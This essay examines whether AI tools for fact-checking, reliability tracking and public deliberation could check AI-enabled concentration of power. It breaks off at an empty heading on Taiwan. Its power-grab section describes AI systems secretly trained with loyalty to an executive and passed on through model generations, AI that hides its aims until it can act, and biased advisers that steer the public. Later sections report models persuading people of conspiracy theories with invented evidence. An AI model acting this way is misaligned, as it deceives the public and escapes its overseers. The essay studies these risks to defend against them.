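# Can AI tools for public reasoning and deliberation check AI-enabled concentration of power?

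## How AI could concentrate power, and what the tools are meant to do

AI-enabled concentration of power means a small group gaining control over major political and economic decisions because AI does work that once needed many people's cooperation. The group could be the executives of an AI company, a head of state with a few aides, some generals, or a mixture. The danger is that so few people direct AI that does what they want. This concern overlaps with, but differs from, the fear that AI systems will escape human control and pursue their own goals.

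Some people who worry that AI could concentrate power also think it could be part of the remedy, through software that helps the public find out what is happening, debate it and act together. Their critics expect the powerful to take over these tools, or expect change to happen too fast for the tools to keep up. Judging between these views first requires a clear idea of how AI would shift power.

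Power is already distributed unequally. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile written for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours by Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. But she also notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns even 1%. The AI industry is much more concentrated. According to Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia took 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, the processing capacity on which AI runs. Concern about this has reached the mainstream. AFP's *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the UN's human rights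 chief likened the way the world governs AI to the Middle Ages, with a few tech barons in charge. A day later, in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) warned that a handful of firms could come to control the AI agents that book, buy and choose on people's behalf.

A lopsided market is still far from the outcome that Hadshar and others fear. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI helps a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A chip monopoly meets at most part of this definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available means of correction would fail. That is a fair demand, and much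 of the dispute over AI tools is about whether it can be met.

### Why power has needed so many people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar co-wrote, starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a broad workforce to keep the economy going. Companies and large projects also depend on many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours. Any of these people can resign, leak information, work slowly or refuse, so anyone who wants something done on that scale has to persuade many others that it is at least tolerable.

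People have leverage over those in power through what they can withhold, such as labour, taxes, votes or obedience. Labour is an unusually secure form of leverage because a state can imprison workers but cannot confiscate their ability to work, as Hadshar explained in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025. Obedience matters most in a crisis, when soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how people could lose influence step by step without anyone seizing power, also discusses this check. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely suffer coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

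AI workforces could remove the need for all this cooperation. At present, a billionaire can turn only so much money into labour, because people have particular skills and object to certain jobs, organisations stop gaining from extra staff beyond some size, and new workers take decades to raise. A company with a capable AI system can run as many copies as its chips allow. Forethought estimated that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies, provided the systems by then use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. An owner can also train the copies to obey. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies govern the systems they use in-house, similarly argues that coups used to require many human conspirators, but that a small group with highly advanced AI might be enough.

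The argument also depends on unequal access to AI. Hadshar concedes that there would be little to fear if AI multiplied everyone's abilities equally. She expects access to be unequal because the rich can buy more compute and developers use their best models internally before anyone else gets them. This premise is the most open to doubt, because strong commercial competition could keep good models widely available. The profile lists such competition among the reasons power might stay dispersed. Hadshar's worry also depended on further AI progress. If AI had permanently stopped improving in late 2025, she would have expected some concentration of power, but within the historical range.

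### Three routes

Hadshar distinguishes deliberate power grabs, the loss of most people's economic value, and damage to the public's ability to understand events.

The power grab is the most dramatic of these, and the one researchers have worked out in most detail. Forethought describes several versions. In one, an army replaces soldiers with AI-controlled robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict. In another, the chief executive of an AI company replaces its engineers with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation passes this loyalty on to the next, and eventually the armed forces buy AI systems that are secretly loyal to him. In a third, a few people keep the best systems for weapons design, hacking and strategy to themselves. They could then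 hack the army's autonomous weapons or, if it has none, secretly build a force of their own. The plotters would not need to command a whole army, since past coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside.

The evidence for this route is mostly reasoning about mechanisms. Forethought cited demonstrations of AI systems that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them, but it conceded that such deception was basic and easy to discover in 2025. It worries that outside auditors may have to inspect a company's systems with weaker AI than the company's own. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, raised the more practical objection that armies buy new technology very slowly. Hadshar replied that the slowness makes her more worried, because an army without practice in vetting AI may suddenly rush to adopt it. Her reply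 has some force, but only if a war scare or an arms race causes that rush.

AI could concentrate power through the economy without anyone plotting to seize it. If AI systems can do nearly all paid work, wages fall, income flows to the owners of capital, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of citizens. Governments would then lose their self-interested reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. The nearest precedent is oil states. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil supplies about 90% of state revenue in Equatorial Guinea, 70% in the Gulf states and 30% in Norway, and only Norway is a healthy democracy. Norway may be the exception because it had strong institutions before the oil arrived, which would be a good sign for today's democracies, or because it depends less on oil, which would be a bad sign for any country that ends up drawing nearly all its revenue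 from AI. There are too few countries in this comparison to tell which explanation is right.

Redistribution would help with poverty, and Hadshar expects rich countries to attempt it. It would do less for people's leverage, since a person who lives on a state payment has no labour to withhold. Qureshi countered that pensioners and the unemployed produce little and still have the vote. That is true, and Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to abolish elections. She fears that party machines run by biased AI systems will pick the candidates, who will compete over the size of state payments while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment outside the electoral process.

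Damage to public understanding, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference, is the least studied route to concentrated power, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Some of the damage would be unintended, because AI companies work in secret and events may move too fast for people to follow. Some would be deliberate, such as building AI advisers that favour their makers' interests or using AI to tailor lobbying campaigns to each legislator. One reason for scepticism is research co-written by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which Qureshi cited. It found that most people still get their news from mainstream outlets and are harder to fool than the alarm about misinformation implies. Hadshar did not dispute the finding, but she expects people to start getting their news through AI systems. She worries less about the average voter than about how journalists and supreme courts will get their information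 in ten or twenty years. She also allows that AI may leave everyone better informed than before, though the powerful could still be much better informed than everyone else.

### How the routes feed one another

A fictional story in the 80,000 Hours profile combines the routes to concentrated power. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists can, and its technology quickly moves months ahead of its rivals'. The US government, fearing China, merges the country's AI work under a classified council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

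By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes and unemployment is climbing. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its competitor Paradox AI, which would give one company control of 60% of the compute behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology and are quietly biased towards Apex, forecast collapse and a Chinese victory if the merger is blocked. Citizens consult their own AI advisers, mostly cheaper versions of Apex or Paradox products, which say the merger is good for the country. The president's proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council, but they already get what they want from it.

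In this scenario, Apex gains power without military force. Its money makes it too important to cross, its place on the council lets it supply the advice, and that advice keeps everyone else from noticing what is happening. The scenario, which the profile calls stylised, depends on many assumptions, including a runaway lead for one company, a government that centralises, and bias too subtle for outsiders to detect. Without that lead, rival models could expose the bias.

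Qureshi's objection to all such scenarios is that almost nobody wants them to happen. Ordinary citizens would lose, and so would most billionaires, rival companies and sitting politicians. Hadshar gives two main reasons why these people might still fail to prevent them. Events could move too quickly for institutions to respond, or people could be too distracted by war, unemployment and other news to see what was happening until too late. If she is right, the majority's main difficulties would be noticing what is happening and coordinating a response, and software might help with both.

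### What the tools would do

Epistemic tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true or likely, such as fact-checkers, source tracers and forecasters. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes one called "community notes for everything". When someone reads a misleading health claim on any website, the tool shows a short piece of context next to it that a large share of readers have found helpful.

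Deliberative tools are software that helps many people exchange views and find positions they can share. For example, if a town were divided over closing its high street to cars, thousands of residents could type in short opinions and mark which of their neighbours' opinions they agree with. The software would then pick out proposals that both drivers and cyclists accept, such as a weekend closure with free parking nearby. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes more ambitious uses, in which AI would handle complicated negotiations among many parties or act as a trusted go-between for people who will not show each other their secrets.

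Notes on health claims and a truce in a parking dispute fall far short of stopping Apex. Supporters see three ways such tools might check power.

One purpose of these tools is to expose selfish behaviour in politics. Forethought imagines automated investigators that search public sources for evidence of it. In the Apex story, a reporter with such a tool might have shown that the council's forecasts always favoured Apex. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (Hadshar, 2026) argues, as part of its case for epistemic tools, that they could do a lot even if only journalists and other influential people used them.

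Exposure changes little if each person who learns the truth expects everyone else to stay quiet, so the tools are also meant to help many people coordinate. For example, an officer deciding whether to back a coup wants above all to know what the other officers will do, and a single battalion can win if it convinces the rest of the army that it has already won. Software that quickly and reliably showed people how many others were ready to refuse could defeat such a bluff. Hadshar thinks easier coordination might leave the majority stronger than it has ever been, but she also points out that plotters could use the same software to organise themselves.

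The remaining way is to give the public a say in decisions before anything has gone wrong. The Collective Intelligence Project tries to do this with what it calls alignment assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate on how AI should behave or be governed. An assembly on the Apex merger would have given the president the participants' conclusions to weigh against the council's models.

### Where the sides part

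Three questions divide those who put their hopes in these tools from those who do not.

AI tools for public reasoning may favour whoever runs them over the truth. A fact-checker that millions of people consult can correct errors honestly, but a company could use it just as effectively to make a merger look harmless. The citizens in the Apex story asked an AI for advice, but they had no way to tell that it was the wrong one to ask.

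A newspaper can publish an exposé without anyone's permission, but an assembly's recommendation has no effect until a government or a company adopts it. Whether they have to adopt it depends on law, contracts, elections and fear of the public's reaction, none of which has much to do with the quality of the software.

Coordination works by threatening to withhold something, so it depends on people still having something the powerful need. It is uncertain when people might lose this leverage, and it may grow before it shrinks. Hadshar thinks AI could take over desk work first and raise wages for manual labour for a while, which would temporarily give workers more bargaining power and time to strengthen their institutions. An army that had already replaced its soldiers with AI could cut this period short, even if manual workers were still well paid.

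## The case that better-informed people can stop a power grab

In April 2026 Hadshar wrote a short note on why better public understanding could keep a small group from taking power. She spent half an hour on it and deliberately argued only one side, expecting others to make the opposing case. It is still worth reading closely because she specifies where in a political system an informed public would make a difference.

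Hadshar points out that people who dismantle democracies or stage coups have often tried to control information. She cites Boese and colleagues, who found that freedom of expression and the freedoms of civil society are usually the first to be lost, and Singh, who treats coups as coordination games in which control of information is key. She expects AI to raise the stakes. It could make public understanding better than it has ever been, and she thinks good and bad understanding will each become more self-reinforcing than they used to be.

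Her own footnotes cite work that complicates this history. In *How Democracies Die*, Levitsky and Ziblatt describe leaders who capture the courts and the police first, and Sato and colleagues also report that the separation of powers declines before media freedom. If courts usually lose their independence first, there may be no independent judges left to act on accurate reporting.

Hadshar's main argument is that voters who correctly understood their own interests would deny a power grab the majority it needs, unless concentrated power really did benefit them. She cites research by Riedl and colleagues showing that a strong party captured the legislature in Hungary, India and Turkey. In Venezuela, a populist president overrode other institutions by appealing directly to voters. Both methods need a majority. Courts and legislatures also respond to public opinion. If people could see that a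 better-funded Congress served them, Congress would be more likely to vote itself the money, and judges would more readily resist an order that everyone recognised as a power grab. These predictions are plausible, but Hadshar offers no case in which they came true.

She concedes two gaps. First, an executive may be strong enough to ignore public opinion and present the country with a fait accompli. She responds by asking why people who understood events so well wouldn't have seen this coming and organised against it. Second, an executive may collude with powerful private actors against the public. She doesn't respond to this one, which is awkward because the Apex story is largely about a company and a government council that come to depend on each other.

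Some of the tools would work with only a few users, which makes the argument stronger than if every voter had to install new software. Hadshar's examples include reporters using automated investigators, lawyers and economists tracing where a claim came from, and a handful of officials using an assistant that warns them before they do something they will regret. Other tools need wide use before they do much good, and she admits that forecasting software for influential people could help the wrong people.

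Her last point is that nobody has to pass a law before building such tools, whereas most other remedies need the cooperation of a government or an AI company. She therefore expects that if these tools fail, it will be for different reasons from the other remedies, which makes them worth having as a hedge. This independence is only partial, because many of the tools would run on models that AI companies own, and a company with political ambitions could bias them or cut off access.

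### Two designs, from input to likely failure

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) lists nineteen tools that AI could soon make possible. The two most relevant to powerful people are reliability tracking, which would rate their public statements, and structured transparency, which would compare an institution's public claims with its private records.

Reliability tracking starts with a database of everything a public figure has said on the record. A language model picks out specific claims, dates them and sorts them into statements of fact, predictions and promises. It then compares the facts with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person did and when. Readers see a rating for each kind of claim in their browser, with a warning for bad records, and they can inspect or change the scoring. An AI executive might be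 accurate about chips but habitually wrong about jobs. Forethought considers such tracking more or less feasible today, at a cost of between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person assessed.

Scoring is harder when a claim is vague or the subject is controversial. Forethought's best guess for controversial subjects is to label them as controversial or let users choose which sources to trust. Letting users choose would limit the power of whoever runs the tracker, but it could leave each political camp with its own set of ratings. Public figures could protect their scores by saying only dull things or deleting predictions that turned out wrong, so the tracker would have to detect both. The social obstacles look worse than the technical ones. People with poor records would have strong reasons to sue, call the ratings biased, or launch a rival tracker that rates them more favorably.

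Structured transparency deals with information that institutions don't publish. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Under Forethought's design, an institution would regularly deposit operational data in a secure system run for an oversight body, which would also collect the institution's press releases, budgets and filings. AI would compare the public claims with the internal records and look for decisions that broke normal procedure. Human investigators would receive only the suspicious cases, ranked by severity, so people would never see most of the data.

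An institution with something to hide could falsify the records it deposits, perhaps using AI. False alarms could ruin the reputation of a department that makes only ordinary mistakes, so Forethought suggests giving institutions a right to respond with further data. A modest version of the tool would help existing inspectors get through records they are already allowed to see. A more ambitious version, with continuous access, would probably need legislation, which the institutions concerned might fight. It would then lose the advantage Hadshar values, that nobody needs a new law.

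Both designs also assume that the AI reports honestly. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Finnveden and colleagues proposed explicit standards of truthfulness for AI systems and institutions to check compliance. Forethought's "epistemic virtue evals" continue this idea with public tests of whether AI models are biased, flattering or manipulative. One of these, the flip test, presents a model with the same situation twice and changes only which organisation stands to gain. It would have exposed bias in Apex's adviser if the adviser had approved the merger with Apex as the buyer but opposed it with an unrelated company as the buyer. Because a developer could train its model to pass known tests, Forethought proposes varying them.

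Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues more broadly for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, including defence against misinformation. He calls this approach d/acc. Forethought now applies similar reasoning to coordination software, looking for "defense-favoured" versions.

### Does AI dialogue favour the truth?

Better information can stop a power grab only if it changes people's minds. Believers in conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether it can, because many psychologists thought such beliefs met emotional needs that evidence could not address.

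Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute those reasons. The rest talked to it about an unrelated topic. Belief fell by about 20% in the first group, and in the experiment with follow-ups it was no higher ten days or two months later. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected the study's data, which reduced the main sample from 2,190 to 2,044, but the 20% drop and its persistence still held.

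To find out why these conversations change beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, varied one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate, or halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference. But when the AI was forbidden to use facts and reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.9 in the standard conversation. The comparisons were too small to rule out modest effects from the other features, but they suggest that evidence accounts for most of the change in belief. This supports Hadshar's argument, which depends on people responding to evidence even when it is unwelcome.

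This is less encouraging if people respond equally well to invented evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments were false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100. The last three rows come from an experiment that explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence.

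| Model | Rise when AI argued for the theory | Fall when AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage unless the model's instructions or training gave it one. GPT-5.2, the other model in the last experiment, mostly refused to mislead people and argued against the theories instead, so belief fell by 14 points among those it was supposed to convince. A developer can therefore build a model that resists this use, but three of the four developers had not. Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

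Some of the results favour the truth. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for it moved 7% that far. Hearing the case against a theory made people much less willing to post in its favour, while hearing the case for it had little effect on what they would post. When a correction followed the misleading conversations, belief in the theory ended up lower than it had started. Research ethics required an immediate correction for everyone who had been misled, so the experiments cannot show how long a planted belief lasts without one, and a political movement would be unlikely to send one.

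Perhaps people learn over time which AI to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving participants five conversations about reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right only 38%. People in a preliminary test did about as well as chance on the questions, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Voters judging an economic forecast are often in the same position. These results strengthen the case for reliability tracking, which would supply some of the missing feedback, provided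 people trusted the tracker.

On political issues, the methods that make AI more persuasive can also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and more than 466,000 of the models' claims were checked. The best strategy was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. But with that strategy, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The paper estimates that an AI built for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by about 16 points and get nearly 30% of its claims wrong, compared with 16% across all the experimental conditions.

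The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of saying more. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Campaigners may therefore lose little persuasive power by insisting on accuracy, though dishonest ones have no reason to do so. The changes in opinion faded more than the changes in conspiracy beliefs did. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change in opinion.

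A weakness of all these experiments is that the participants agreed to take part and, in most cases, were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long, fact-heavy political argument with a machine. That reluctance would limit both propaganda and honest correction, unless the arguments reach people through an assistant they already use for other things.

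### Forethought's warnings about its own proposals

If people cannot easily tell a misleading tool from an honest one, the order in which tools become popular matters a lot. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of trust lock-in, in which a tool keeps public trust it does not deserve because it is already widely used. Someone with an agenda could design such a tool on purpose, but Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre product will arrive early and that commercial incentives will lead it to recommend itself and disparage its rivals.

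It replies that some tool will get the advantage of being early in any case, so people who worry about lock-in would do harm by holding back. It also recommends tools whose inner workings outsiders can audit, so that people have a record to consult when they disagree about which ones deserve trust. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that ordinary users would not notice the problem unaided. Auditors would have to find it and then persuade people to switch, possibly against the tool's own advice.

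Auditing is harder where nobody can establish the right answer. Auditors can eventually check a forecast of next year's inflation against the actual figure, but a clarification of a moral or conceptual question may only feel right. Developers who train AI on what people find helpful could end up rewarding persuasiveness. Forethought calls the resulting drift away from truth "epistemic misalignment" and says it has no clear picture of the solution.

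It also warns that, as AI takes over research and software development, whoever is willing to spend the most on compute will be able to build the strongest tools quickly. Good fact-checking now depends on editorial judgement, which responsible organisations tend to have more of, and automation would erode that advantage. An organisation with the best tools could also use its better information to gain money or political success, and so stay ahead.

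Persuasion research is mixed on how large this advantage would be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched their subjects and could win bonuses. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters. Anyone arguing in text without AI is therefore at a disadvantage against someone who has it.

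Having the largest model may matter less for persuasion than how the model is trained later. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. With extra training for persuasion, a model small enough to run on a laptop matched or beat one of those versions. Newspapers and opposition parties could exploit this, but so could propagandists. These results cover only persuasion, and greater computing power might matter more for investigation or forecasting.

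Forethought responds to the problem of compute by urging philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund public-interest tools early. It admits that organisations with both enough money and good incentives may be hard to find. If so, it suggests that smaller groups test the tools richer ones build, which should cost less than building them. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that people can influence the order in which AI changes the world, and that better ways of understanding and deciding would be useful before the most powerful systems arrive.

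The most direct risk, which Hadshar raised about coordination tools, is that plotters could use them too. Confidential negotiation software could help AI companies collude against the public or help a few officers plan a coup. Plotters could also use what Forethought calls charter tech, which would analyse a constitution or a company's rules for weaknesses. A legislature could use it to close a loophole before an ambitious president found it, but the president could run the same analysis first.

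Forethought defends work on coordination tools by arguing that somebody will build them anyway, probably with less care, and that the public may need them to organise against the abuses they make possible. It favours designs that are hard to misuse, such as group discussions that everyone can inspect, and it wants charter tech to be widely available. But officers who mean to refuse an illegal order need secrecy from their commanders, which open designs don't provide, and software that gave them secrecy would give it to conspirators too. Forethought does not claim to have solved this problem, and says it is not yet confident which coordination tools are best to build and has seen no convincing analysis of that question from anyone else.

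## The case that public deliberation can hold AI companies and governments to account

Unlike officers who plan to refuse an illegal order, who need secrecy, citizens who want a say in how companies build and test AI need to make their demands in public, because a demand that nobody hears puts no pressure on anyone. At present they have little say. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026, and a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate safety testing. The companies say they modelled the authority on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that self-regulation works for brokers only because a government agency oversees it, and that the AI companies' version has no overseer.

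Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project to bring the public into decisions about AI. Its *Alignment Assemblies* argues that choices about when to release a model, or how much risk is acceptable, fall by default to a small fraction of the people they affect, and that public processes could bring out information the decision-makers lack. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, and the economist Glen Weyl make a broader case in *Plurality* (2024) for technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. They contrast this with futures in which AI and its experts, or private wealth, run society. In *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), Aviv Ovadya proposed that technology companies hand their most contested policies to panels of ordinary people selected by lottery. A company using these panels would not have to choose between its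 chief executive's preferences and pressure from politicians.

These proponents all think deliberation can now be cheap enough to use often. Citizens' assemblies have usually had tens or hundreds of members, and a Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary argues that AI can make larger ones possible. In an interview published by archive.tw (2025), Tang described online assemblies of about 45 rooms with ten people in each. Software prompts quiet members to speak and cuts interruptions short, while language models summarise all the rooms at once, a job that used to take students days.

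They also think politicians find a shared position hard to ignore, because they can't dismiss it as the other camp's demand. According to Tang, Taiwan's legislature passed proposals from one assembly while no party held a majority. This reasoning applies best to people who need votes. A company's executives can ignore a shared position more safely, unless customers, staff or regulators take it up.

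### Ranking by agreement across groups

Finding a shared position among thousands of opinions requires a way to rank them. One method, called bridging, ranks statements by their support across opposed groups rather than by their total support. The social network X uses it in Community Notes, which shows corrections written by readers under misleading posts. An algorithm uses past ratings to estimate each rater's viewpoint and how generously they rate, then scores each note only on the approval that these two factors don't explain, so a thousand ratings from one political side do little to raise a note's score. The drawback is that most proposed notes never appear.

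Polis, an open-source program that Taiwan has used since the mid-2010s, applies bridging to policy. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software maps participants so that people who vote alike sit close together, and then divides the map into opinion groups. Nobody has to declare a party. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, give the formula for what Polis calls group-aware consensus, in which the score of a statement *s* is the product of the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees with it:

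GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

Suppose the town arguing about its high street splits into a group of 80 people and a group of 20. Keeping the street open to cars at all times wins 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller, which makes 76 supporters and a score of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A weekend closure with free parking nearby wins 60% of each group. It has only 60 supporters, but its score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it ranks higher. (Polis also nudges each percentage towards one half to allow for small numbers of votes, which this example ignores.)

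The formula ignores group size, so a group of 20 has as much influence as a group of 80. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also lets them veto statements. If only 5% of the smaller group supports a statement, its score cannot exceed 0.05, even if everyone in the larger group supports it.

A few AI executives would be far too small a faction to form their own opinion group, so the veto is a smaller obstacle to checking power than bridging's tendency to favor bland statements. Almost everyone agrees that AI should be honest, but a proposal to break up a company will probably divide people, however good the reasons for it. Bridging will therefore tend to rank the statement about honesty first.

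### An AI that drafts the compromise

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new statements, while Polis can only rank statements that people have already written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

A small group gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member privately writes an opinion. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement. The system drafts revisions in response, selects among them in the same way, and leaves the final choice to the group.

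In trials with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. Successful statements kept the majority's position but incorporated dissenters' criticisms, and the main findings held in a virtual assembly that matched the British population. The preference for the machine was narrow, but for large-scale use it may be enough that it does no worse than people, since it can serve many groups at once.

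The main objection is that the mediator decides what everyone else gets to see. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that any automated summary shows some views and leaves out others, and that people should be able to trace the summary back to their own words and contest it. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials could reject a poor statement, but they could not choose one the machine had not shown them. A human mediator has the same power over a single discussion, but a company that supplied the mediator for a whole country would have it over every discussion. The persuasion trials suggest that such a model could also be good at persuading people.

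Bias could arise without anyone intending it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 AI models with surveys of 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the surveys. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group can converge on something false. And people may not want AI involved. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, report an "AI penalty", meaning that people have a lower opinion of deliberation when AI helps to run it.

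### Anthropic's two constitutions

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the American public what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, so it could use the answers directly to train a model.

The team recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people who had never come across generative AI. Using a version of Polis, the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers had some control over the agenda. They wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, and their moderation left 275 statements in all. They removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity because they judged that a constitution could not give the model the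 means to do it. That was a fair technical point in 2023, but it kept a question about how AI should respond to wrongdoing out of the public constitution.

Huang and colleagues then added statements in order of group-aware consensus, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off score was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% support in each of the two opinion groups that Polis found. Anthropic reported at the time that about half the content overlapped with its own rules. The public put more weight than Anthropic did on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

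A model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers had no direct measure of how faithfully it followed the public's rules. Still, the result removes one excuse for ignoring the public, namely that its rules would make the product worse.

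Anthropic did not switch Claude to the public constitution. According to its documentation for Claude 3, released in 2024, it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but not from the public. The new constitution requires Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The public might well have wanted this rule, but Anthropic can rewrite it without asking anyone.

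Anthropic still listens to its users. Landemore notes that in 2025 it used an AI to interview nearly 81,000 of them, in 159 countries, about how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. A company can learn what its customers want from such interviews without giving them any part in writing the rules.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI has a similar rulebook, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between five and twenty prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained the rankings. Participants did not read or debate the rulebook. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political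 content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier been trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with people partly because of that training and not because the rulebook agreed with them. Participants could also disagree only about situations OpenAI had thought to show them, and their answers could not show whether they thought OpenAI should be writing the rules at all.

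Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest, without checking with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially platform-level rules, which override the instructions of developers and users, so the public had the most influence over the lowest-ranking rules.

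OpenAI had a reason to keep the final decision. Someone ranking answers to a single prompt has no reason to consider what happens when a model gives the same answer to millions of people, whereas the reviewers considered whether looser rules could permit mass manipulation. Anyone worried about concentrated power should want someone to consider that risk. But participants could have considered it too if OpenAI had briefed them and let them discuss it with one another, as an assembly does.

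### Taiwan's assembly and the anti-fraud law

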